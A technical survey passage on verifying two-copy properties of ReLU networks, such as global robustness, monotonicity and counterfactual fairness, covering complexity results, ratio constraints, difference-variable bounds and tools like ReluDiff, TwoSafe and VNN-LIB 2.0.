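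The second copy similarly adds work when the verifier splits the input ranges. Cutting three features into ten pieces each gives 1,000 boxes for one copy and a million pairs of boxes for two. If the two inputs must be closer together than the width of a piece, the verifier only has to compare each box with itself and its immediate neighbours, which leaves fewer than 27,000 pairs. Comparing each box only with itself would be unsound, because it would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a cut. Doubling the number of inputs could slow Mosaic, the exact method from the previous section, even more, because its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in that number.

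The second copy does not, however, change the complexity class. Wurm proves that monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear input constraints, as are ordinary requirements on one copy. Membership in co-NP means that every false requirement has a short certificate. The certificate used for one copy, a list of ReLU phases, also works for two if it covers both.

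To prove hardness, Wurm converts a logical formula into a network g with values between 0 and 1. g reaches 1 if the formula has a solution and is zero everywhere otherwise. A final neuron takes g and a new input t, also between 0 and 1, and computes max(0, g − t). If g is always zero, so is the output, and the network is monotone in t. If g has a positive value c somewhere, the output there drops from c at t = 0 to zero at t = c. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established the result for a broader family of monotonicity rules, as Wurm acknowledges.

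These results are a poor guide to running times. A second copy can square an exponential running time without changing the complexity class, because the square of an exponential is still exponential. If a verifier's running time doubled with each ReLU, using two copies would halve the size of the networks it could handle. Ratio equations would put the query outside co-NP unless NP = ∃ℝ, whether it uses one copy or two.

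In practice, the second copy has required a lot of computation. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) report in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* that exact methods could not certify global robustness within a day for networks with more than 64 neurons.

### How the copies lose precision

The second copy also loosens the verifier's bounds, so the verifier has to do more splitting. For example, let h = max(0, x) and h′ = max(0, x′) be the two copies of a single ReLU, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and |x − x′| ≤ 0.1. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so h − h′ is at most 0.1.

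If the verifier bounds each copy separately, it ignores the constraint between the inputs. Both h and h′ then range from 0 to 1, so their difference can be as large as 1.

A single linear program that contains both triangle relaxations and the input constraint gives a tighter bound. The first triangle gives h ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the second gives h′ ≥ 0 and h′ ≥ x′. The worst point is x = 0.1 and x′ = 0, where h can be 0.55 while h′ is 0, so the bound on h − h′ is 0.55, which is still more than five times the true value.

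Bringing the inputs closer together hardly tightens the bound. For a tolerance ε, the bound on the output difference is (1 + ε)/2, so the relaxation allows the outputs to differ by 0.5 even when x and x′ are identical. This happens because the linear program does not encode that both copies apply the same function, so one copy can take a value at the top of its triangle while the other takes a value at the bottom.

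Splitting on the sign of x tightens the upper bound on h − h′ to 0.1. Where x ≥ 0, h equals x and h′ is at least x′, so the difference is at most 0.1. Where x ≤ 0, h is zero and the difference can't be positive. Proving that h′ − h is also at most 0.1 requires a split on the sign of x′. These splits take little computation for one neuron, but in a large network nearly every unstable ReLU may need them.

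The problem also appears in Wang and colleagues' slightly larger example network, which has two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU at the output. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. Joining two copies of the triangle relaxation only at the inputs gives a bound of about 1.34, nearly seven times that. (Wang and colleagues print a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this relaxation, but their own bounds of 0 to 1.44 on each output already limit the difference to 1.44.) Better bounds on the individual copies wouldn't solve the problem. Each copy's exact output range is 0 to 1.25, so analysing the copies separately can't prove a bound below 1.25 on the difference.

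### When ratios join the two copies

Ratio features make the property harder to state. In the credit network, both copies must obey D = I·R. Under the textbook definition of monotonicity in income, I increases while every other feature stays fixed. But when D is positive, fixing D and R also fixes I. The two copies can then only receive identical applicants, so the verifier proves the property for any network.

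The author of the query has to decide what stays fixed, because the choice can reverse the result. The bank's score from earlier sections was D − 1.5·I. If debt is fixed, the score falls as income rises. If the debt-to-income ratio is fixed at 2, debt rises with income, so the score equals 0.5·I and rises too.

Some ratios between the copies need no approximation. For positive x, a limit such as x′/x ≤ 1.1 becomes x′ ≤ 1.1·x, which is linear. A query can therefore require that the second applicant earns at most 10% more than the first.

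Requiring the two applicants to have equal debt-to-income ratios is nonlinear. Multiplying out D/I = D′/I′ gives

D·I′ = D′·I

Each product now contains one factor from each copy. The alternative is to introduce one shared variable R and write

D = R·I and D′ = R·I′

Both forms contain two products, but the one with the shared ratio has fewer ranges to split. The table shows how many boxes result from cutting each listed range into equal pieces.

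| Form | Ranges cut | Boxes with 2 pieces each | Boxes with 10 pieces each |
|---|---|---|---|
| D·I′ = D′·I | D, I, D′, I′ | 16 | 10,000 |
| D = R·I, D′ = R·I′ | R, I, I′ | 8 | 1,000 |
| D = R·I, D′ = R·I′ | R only | 2 | 10 |

The last row is usually the best choice. The error of a McCormick envelope is proportional to the width of each factor's range, and R is a factor in both products, so splitting the range of R alone tightens both envelopes. In the first form, no variable appears in both products, so the verifier would have to split at least two ranges, and splitting two ranges into ten pieces each gives 100 boxes.

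The shared ratio is also more precise before any splitting. Suppose incomes range over [2, 4], ratios over [1, 2] and debts over [2, 8], and two applicants both earn 3. If their ratios are equal, their debts must be equal too, but the envelopes of D·I′ and D′·I still allow debts of 5 and 3.5, a difference of 1.5. With a shared R, the debts can differ by at most 1, and cutting the range of R into ten pieces reduces this to 0.1.

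If the network already takes the ratio as a feature, equality across the copies is the linear constraint R = R′. The only remaining products are in the two ratio definitions, D = R·I and D′ = R′·I′, which the copies needed anyway. Even these products can disappear if the second income is a fixed multiple of the first. For example, if I′ = 1.1·I, equal ratios imply D′ = 1.1·D.

The second copy adds much more computation when the two copies don't share ratios. Splitting three independent ratios into 100 boxes each gives a million combinations for one copy, and a trillion for two copies with separate values.

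### A verifier for confident predictions

Athavale and colleagues built the first automated verifier for two-copy properties that take the network's confidence into account. Confidence here means the largest probability that the network assigns to any class. For a threshold κ, their property is

for all x, x′: if x and x′ are similar and the confidence at x exceeds κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

For robustness, two inputs are "similar" if every feature differs by no more than its tolerance. For fairness, the sensitive attributes must differ and all other features must be within tolerance. Both properties allow the decision to change between similar inputs only when the network's confidence is low.

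They construct the product network inside the verifier Marabou by duplicating every variable and constraint. They then search for two similar inputs that the network assigns to different classes, the first with high confidence. Marabou has no operator for "has a different class", so they run a separate query for each class i. Each query requires output i to be the largest output in the first copy and smaller than the largest output in the second.

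The confidence is harder to encode because it comes from a softmax layer, which turns the outputs z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities using exponentials. Athavale and colleagues replace it in two steps. First, if S is the sigmoid function and M is the largest output other than zᵢ, the probability pᵢ of class i satisfies

S(zᵢ − M − log(n − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ S(zᵢ − M)

With two classes the logarithm is zero, so both sides are equal and the formula is exact. The second step approximates the sigmoid by 35 straight segments, with an error of at most 0.005, and uses minimum and maximum operations to select the right segment.

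To keep the proofs sound, the verifier must lower the threshold κ by (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², where n is the number of classes, plus a small amount for the segments. The first term is about 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes, even a κ of 1 would be lowered to 0.5 or less. The soundness theorem only covers approximate confidences above 0.5, so the method could not certify any threshold. Athavale and colleagues give its range as two to five classes.

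The tests used four tabular datasets: German Credit, Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and Law School (bar exam results). The networks had up to 50 neurons. The 2026 study, which shares several authors with this one, reports that the largest had 15 ReLUs, so the figure of 50 may include inputs and outputs.

On the robustness queries, the Adult, Law School and COMPAS networks passed for all confidences above 0.5, with proofs in 50 seconds or less. The German Credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and passed above 0.75. The fairness results were more mixed:

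| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

The last proof took about 400 times as long as the search that found a counterexample at 0.99. COMPAS has three classes, so the confidence given for a counterexample can be wrong. Athavale and colleagues ran the network on one counterexample and measured a true confidence of 0.969. For ethnicity, the network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the method leaves the range in between undecided.

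The proofs may establish less than they seem to. If no input reaches a confidence of 0.999, the property holds trivially at that threshold, and Athavale and colleagues did not check whether any input does. The German Credit network also had an accuracy of only 0.71, and 70% of applicants in the dataset are good risks, so always answering "good" would be almost as accurate. Athavale and colleagues write that this network is robust above a confidence of 0.75 for all input distances. If so, one prediction above that confidence fixes the class of every applicant with the same categorical features, whatever their other features are. A nearly constant network would behave this way, and constant networks satisfy every two-copy property in this section.

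The method failed on larger networks. Athavale and colleagues (2026) limited each query to two hours and 32 GB of memory. The table shows the results for confidence-based robustness with an input tolerance of 0.001.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Result of the 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 7 | proved in about 2 s |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | spurious counterexamples, or no answer in time |
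| Aircraft advisories | 5 | 300 | no answer in time |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | out of memory |

The spurious counterexamples for the five-class particle network came from the softmax approximation. The timeouts and memory failures seem to be due more to the two copies, although extra classes also add queries.

### Two copies of a logic circuit

Building the network from logic gates can make the two-copy query easier. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each neuron is a two-input gate, such as NAND or XOR. Training selects the gates, and the finished network is a circuit that works only with zeros and ones, so numerical features must first be sorted into buckets, at most 20 per feature in these experiments.

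Two copies of such a circuit, together with the similarity and confidence conditions, form one logical formula that a SAT solver can decide exactly. Confidence is the number of active output gates for the winning class divided by the total number of active output gates. Since this requires no softmax, the encoding produces no spurious counterexamples.

Kresse and colleagues used the same four datasets and a five-class version of Adult. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so up to 900 gates per copy. For each network, they searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which it is fair with respect to gender or ethnicity, with a limit of eight hours. Nearly every search finished, except on German Credit, the dataset with the most features, where most networks with more than 100 gates per layer ran out of time. They also confirmed that some input reaches each fairness threshold,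 a check missing from the 2024 study.

The size of the speedup is hard to judge. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the running times reported by Athavale and colleagues, even after corresponding with them. They left out a direct comparison because some queries reported at under a minute took several minutes. A gate is also much simpler than a ReLU neuron, and the number of gates doesn't indicate the size of an equivalent ReLU network. The circuits matched or exceeded the accuracy of the 2024 networks, except for the smallest COMPAS circuits.

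Buckets could also simplify ratio constraints. With 20 buckets each for income, debt and their ratio, there are only 8,000 combinations, and a script could list the ones that real applicants can produce. The circuit's output depends only on the buckets, so within one copy this list would replace D = I·R without loss. Kresse and colleagues didn't test this. A rule that compares exact ratios across the copies would need a longer list that covers pairs of applicants.

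## How can the two copies share work?

The two copies apply the same function to related inputs. A verifier can use this by giving each neuron a difference variable, equal to its value in the first copy minus its value in the second, and bounding these variables layer by layer alongside the ordinary values. The output bounds then reflect the constraint between the two inputs, which they would not if the verifier bounded each copy separately.

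### Following a difference through a layer

Write Δx for x − x′, and likewise for other values. Both copies compute their weighted sums with the same weights W and constants b, so subtracting z′ = W·x′ + b from z = W·x + b gives

Δz = W·Δx

The constants cancel and the equation is exact.

A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so Δh = λ·Δz for some λ between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens in each combination of phases.

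| First copy | Second copy | Δh | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | Δz | λ = 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | λ = 0 |
| active | inactive | z | 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz |
| inactive | active | −z′ | Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0 |
| active | unstable | the smaller of z and Δz | Δh ≤ z and Δh ≤ Δz |
| unstable | inactive | max(0, z) | the usual triangle relaxation |
| unstable | unstable | any of the first four rows | between 0 and Δz |

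The two combinations not listed are the last two mixed cases with the copies swapped.

In the bottom row, Δh lies between 0 and Δz, whichever sign Δz has. On a graph of Δh against Δz, this region consists of two triangles that meet at the origin. If Δz ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the smallest convex set containing both triangles is a trapezoid:

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l)

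The upper line has the same formula as in the triangle relaxation of a single ReLU. But l and u now bound the difference between the two copies instead of the neuron's own value, so they are close to zero when the inputs are close.

In the single-ReLU example, the inputs range from −1 to 1 and differ by at most 0.1. The bounds become

(Δz − 0.1)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δz + 0.1)/2

Δz is at most 0.1, so Δh is too, and the same argument gives a lower bound of −0.1. These are the true bounds, and finding them needs no splitting. Two triangle relaxations joined only at the inputs gave a bound of 0.55. When the inputs were identical, they still allowed a difference of 0.5, whereas the new bound is zero.

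The trapezoid still has some error, since it allows Δh to be as large as 0.05 when Δz = 0. Splitting on the sign of Δz removes this error because each case keeps only one of the two triangles.

In a monotonicity check, the input constraint sometimes fixes the sign of the difference between the two copies' ReLU inputs. For example, if x₁ rises while x₂ stays fixed in the network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), both ReLU inputs rise by the same amount as x₁. Neither ReLU's output can fall, so y can't fall either, and proving this takes one pass through the network. Triangle relaxations applied to each copy separately allow y to fall by 2, so they don't prove monotonicity.

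### Where the method came from

Researchers first used difference variables to compare two versions of a network on the same input. Engineers often compress a network by rounding its weights or removing connections, and want to prove that the outputs barely change. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, gave the first method that follows the differences through both networks in step. If the second network has weights V, the weighted sum needs an extra term:

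W·x − V·x′ = W·Δx + (W − V)·x′

The extra term vanishes when the two networks are identical.

One example compares a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons to a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting the two ranges bounds the difference in outputs between −25.76 and 22.93. Merging the two networks into one and running an ordinary verifier narrows this only to between −21.36 and 19.13. Following the differences through the two networks narrows it to between −0.53 and 6.81.

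Paulsen and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could prove that a network agrees with an identical copy of itself. ReluVal, which splits input ranges, ran for several hours without an answer, and DeepPoly, which doesn't split, could never prove it. ReluDiff proved it in under a second. It also proved 745 of 842 properties of aircraft, digit-recognition and activity-recognition networks, while no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. Those tools predate the branch-and-bound verifiers that now lead the field, so the margin is out of date.

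ReluDiff's rules for two unstable ReLUs were looser than the trapezoid. In the single-ReLU example, they would give a range of −0.1 to 1, because one end uses the neuron's own upper limit. Paulsen and colleagues note that a tighter limit is valid but that they had not proved it when they submitted the paper. Later in 2020, *NeuroDiff* reduced the error further with convex approximations.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents a newer tool, VeryDiff, which represents the two networks' values and their differences as zonotopes. Tracking the differences let VeryDiff verify larger input regions on digit-recognition networks when the two networks' outputs had to differ by no more than a fixed amount, but slowed it down when the networks only had to choose the same class.

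A likely reason is that the chosen class depends on which score is highest. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can alter the chosen class, so a tight bound on that change doesn't help much. A confidence threshold excludes near-ties, and VeryDiff did gain from difference tracking on two families of benchmarks with such a threshold.

### Linking every pair of neurons

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to global robustness, where two copies of the same network receive different inputs. Earlier encodings linked the copies only at the inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues' interleaving twin-network encoding links them at every hidden neuron and uses the trapezoid above.

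In their small example from the previous section, each input changes by at most 0.1 and the output by at most 0.2, but linking the copies only at the inputs gave a bound of about 1.34. The hidden neurons' arguments are x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and −0.5·x₁ + x₂, and the output neuron's argument is h₁ − h₂. The interleaved bound follows in three steps:

1. Each hidden argument changes by at most 0.15, so the trapezoid gives Δh₁ ≤ (Δz₁ + 0.15)/2 and Δh₂ ≥ (Δz₂ − 0.15)/2.
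2. Subtracting gives Δh₁ − Δh₂ ≤ (Δz₁ − Δz₂)/2 + 0.15. Since Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 1.5·Δx₁ − 0.5·Δx₂, which is at most 0.2, the output neuron's argument changes by at most 0.25.
3. Wang and colleagues apply the trapezoid to the output neuron with the cruder limits of ±0.3, which come from adding 0.15 and 0.15. The result is (0.25 + 0.3)/2 = 0.275.

Using the limits of ±0.25 from step 2 instead would tighten the final bound to 0.25.

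On larger networks, they bound each neuron using only the two or three layers before it and keep the exact ReLU cases for a limited number of neurons, chosen by how loose the relaxation is. The table compares this method with an exact mixed-integer program. The first four networks predict fuel consumption, with an input tolerance of 0.001. The last classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 2/255, and its figures are for one of its ten outputs.

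| Hidden neurons | Exact method: time | Interleaved method: time | Largest output change | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 5,824 | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

The figures marked "at least" come from attacks on the inputs in the dataset, so the true maximum may be higher. For the largest network, the proved bound is almost three times the change the attack found. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the relaxation and how much from the attack missing worse cases.

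Wang and colleagues used a bound of this kind to check a simulated car that estimates its distance to the car ahead from camera images. Image changes of up to 2/255 could alter the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730, the network's largest error on unaltered images in their dataset, gives 0.1298, which is below the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. But the network's error could be larger on images outside the dataset, so the safety argument depends on how representative the dataset is.

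### Relating more than two runs

Some properties involve several runs of the network at once. A universal adversarial perturbation, for example, is a single change that, added to each of several inputs, makes the network misclassify all of them. *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) introduces RaVeN, a verifier for such properties. RaVeN bounds each run with an existing method, then bounds the differences between every pair of runs at every layer, so ten runs have 45 pairs. It passes all these bounds as linear constraints to a mixed-integer program, which uses integer variables only for the output requirement. The method is sound but incomplete.

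Their illustrative example shows why the differences matter. The inputs are (14, 11) and (11, 14), and an attacker may add the same change, of up to 6 per coordinate, to both. The network computes the score

max(0, i₁ − i₂) − max(0, i₂ − 2·i₁)

The first input should have a score of at least zero and the second a score of at most zero. The attacker succeeds only if both scores have the wrong sign.

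Whatever the change, the first run's i₁ is 3 higher than the second's and its i₂ is 3 lower. This makes the argument of the first ReLU 6 higher in the first run and the argument of the second ReLU 9 lower. The first run's score therefore cannot be below the second's, so it can't be negative while the second's is positive, and the attack always fails. Computing ranges for each run separately doesn't prove this, because a large enough change can make either score wrong on its own.

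### Differences and confident predictions

The newest of these tools is TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues built on VeryDiff and published in June 2026. It verifies confidence-based global robustness, which their 2024 method could prove only for very small networks.

VeryDiff gives both networks the same input, so TwoSafe needed a new way to describe pairs of nearby inputs. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. For the single-ReLU example, TwoSafe's encoding would be

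x = 0.95·e₀ + 0.05·e₁ and x′ = 0.95·e₀ + 0.05·e₂

The symbol e₀ moves both inputs together, while e₁ and e₂ move them independently. The inputs therefore differ by 0.05·(e₁ − e₂), which is at most 0.1 in size. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that such an encoding covers exactly the allowed pairs. This means x′ cannot go outside its limits, as it can when a query computes x′ as x plus a change.

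The encoding also lets a verifier split the range of e₀ without missing any pairs. Cutting it at zero gives one part with inputs from −1 to 0.05 and another with inputs from −0.05 to 1. Because the parts overlap, a pair on opposite sides of zero still belongs to at least one of them.

The original property applies whenever the network is confident about one of the two inputs. Athavale and colleagues also define a weaker, symmetric version, which is violated only if the network is confident about both inputs and gives them different classes. The weaker version suits systems that send low-confidence cases to a person.

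Difference bounds can prove both versions of the property. If the confidence exceeds τ, the winning score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. For class j to win confidently in one copy and class k in the other, j's lead over k must fall from above 2.2 to below −2.2, a drop of more than 4.4. The symmetric property holds if the difference bounds rule out such a drop for every pair of classes. For the original property, they must rule out any drop of more than 2.2.

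This confidence test is also simpler than the 2024 softmax approximation, which lowered the threshold by about a third for five classes. The test is still approximate, because with five classes a lead of 2.2 guarantees a confidence of only about 0.69. TwoSafe therefore runs the network on each candidate counterexample before reporting it.

The table shows some of the results, with a limit of two hours per query.

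| Network | ReLUs | Input tolerance | Threshold | Original property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no answer | proved in 58 s |
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| Aircraft advisories | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | no answer | proved |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | no answer | counterexample in 11 s |
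| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | no answer | proved in 11 s |

TwoSafe also proved the original property for the aircraft network, in 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7. The 2024 method proved nothing for any of these three networks. The original property is stronger than the symmetric one because it implies it, yet proving it was faster on the particle network at 0.9.

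These results are a large advance on 15 ReLUs, but two of the networks were easier to verify than their size suggests. The aircraft query confines three of the five inputs to narrow ranges, so it covers a small part of the input space. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. TwoSafe also changed the search and the treatment of confidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much the difference bounds contributed.

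The interleaved encoding handled 5,824 neurons in 2022. It bounds how far the scores can move, and the bound may not be tight enough to show that the class stays the same. Athavale and colleagues write that verifiers for global robustness had been limited to tens of neurons, which is true of the confidence-based version but not of the interleaved encoding.

### What the new query format makes possible

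These tools are built to match up the neurons of two networks, but a general-purpose verifier needs the query to state which networks match. Version 1.0 of the query language, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network per query, so users merged the two copies into one model file. Roy and colleagues point out that this prevented solvers from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file was not the one users would deploy.

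Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and constrain the inputs and outputs of all of them. A declaration can also include one of two statements about an earlier network:

- **"equal-to"** means that both declarations use the same model file. Two files that compute the same function do not qualify.
- **"isomorphic-to"** means that the networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after rounding or retraining.

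A query with many copies must link each one directly to the original, because the rules forbid chains of such statements.

Because the two copies are the same network, they can share work even without difference variables. If both have the same input limits, the solver can compute the bounds on each neuron once and use them for both copies. A combination of ReLU phases that is impossible in one copy is then also impossible in the other, so the solver could reuse conflicts between copies, as Elsaleh and colleagues do between queries. A bound or conflict may not hold for the other copy if it depends on input limits that the solver has narrowed in only one. For global robustness, the solver needs to check only one of f(x) − f(x′) > δ and f(x′) − f(x) > δ, because swapping the copies turns one into the other.

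Roy and colleagues expect such transfers to improve efficiency "drastically", but they give no measurements and name no solver that uses the declarations. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, reports speed-ups of 2 to 1,000 times for reading the query files, not for verification. So far, the evidence that sharing helps comes from the specialised tools.

Several leading teams have committed to VNN-LIB 2.0, but a solver can conform to the standard and still accept only one network per query. Each conforming solver has a command that lists the features it supports. VNN-LIB collects these lists in a public database, searchable by requirements such as the type of arithmetic.

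The format also allows products of variables from different networks, so a user can write the rule that two applicants have equal debt-to-income ratios as D·I′ = D′·I. Because the format now also gives access to hidden neurons, a user could add the difference bounds for ReLUs to the query by hand. These bounds are true of any pair of runs, so adding them wouldn't change the answer.

### Does sharing survive ratio constraints?

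The rules for Δz and Δh hold however the query restricts the inputs, so ratio constraints don't invalidate them. The difficulty is to describe the differences between the inputs accurately. Suppose two applicants have the same debt-to-income ratio R. Subtracting D′ = R·I′ from D = R·I gives

D − D′ = R·(I − I′)

The gap in debt now depends on one product instead of two. One factor in that product is the gap in income, which is small when the query compares similar applicants.

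Take the usual ranges, with incomes from 2 to 4 and ratios from 1 to 2, and let the incomes differ by at most 0.1. The gap in income then has a range of width 0.2, so the McCormick envelope of the new product has an error of at most 1 × 0.2/4 = 0.05. The envelopes of R·I and R·I′ each have an error of up to 0.5. The new envelope consists of

- D − D′ ≤ (I − I′) + 0.1·R − 0.1
- D − D′ ≤ 2·(I − I′) − 0.1·R + 0.2
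- D − D′ ≥ (I − I′) − 0.1·R + 0.1
- D − D′ ≥ 2·(I − I′) + 0.1·R − 0.2

All four descriptions are linear in variables the query already has. The next table shows how far apart the two debts can be under each one.

| Largest gap in income | True largest gap in debt | Separate envelopes | With the difference envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.015 | 0.02 |
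| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The separate envelopes are loose because they use only the range of each income, not the limit on the gap. The four new inequalities come from multiplying that limit by R − 1 and 2 − R, just as the original envelope comes from multiplying the ranges of two features.

A fixed range for each gap is too loose for the verifier, because it lets debt rise while income falls. The bank's score from earlier sections is D − 1.5·I, so the scores of two applicants with the same ratio R differ by (R − 1.5)·(I − I′), which is at most 0.05 here. The difference envelope gives exactly this bound. Fixed ranges of ±0.2 for debt and ±0.1 for income give 0.35, and the separate envelopes alone give 1.

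Monotonicity leads to an even simpler form. If the first applicant earns at least as much as the second, multiplying I − I′ ≥ 0 by R − 1 and 2 − R gives

I − I′ ≤ D − D′ ≤ 2·(I − I′)

For the bank's score, this bounds the change between −0.5 and 0.5 times the gap in income, so its sign is uncertain. Splitting the ratio's range at 1.5 removes this uncertainty. As income rises, the score never falls if the ratio is above 1.5 and never rises if it is below 1.5.

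If the two ratios can differ, the gap in debt splits into two products:

D − D′ = R·(I − I′) + I′·(R − R′)

ReluDiff uses the same rearrangement for two networks with different weights. Each product has one factor with a narrow range. If the two incomes differ by at most 0.1 and the two ratios by at most 0.05, each product's envelope has an error of at most 0.05, so the total error is at most 0.1.

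The difference form doesn't reduce the error if the incomes can be anywhere in their range, because the gap then runs from −2 to 2 and the error rises to 1, the same as the two separate errors combined. If the network takes debt as an input, the query also still needs the envelope of D = R·I to bound each debt. The remaining error leaves some ReLU phases uncertain, but this matters less than in a one-copy query because Δh lies between 0 and Δz whatever the phases are.

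TwoSafe and RaVeN don't describe inputs in this form. Athavale and colleagues assume a box with a fixed tolerance for each feature, and Banerjee and colleagues relate two inputs by constant limits on their difference. A user could give either tool the fixed ranges for the gaps, but would lose precision as described above. Adding the four inequalities should require few changes, since both tools finish by solving a program with linear constraints. However, TwoSafe uses that program only to check the outputs, after it has bounded the hidden neurons, so the inequalities wouldn't tighten those bounds.
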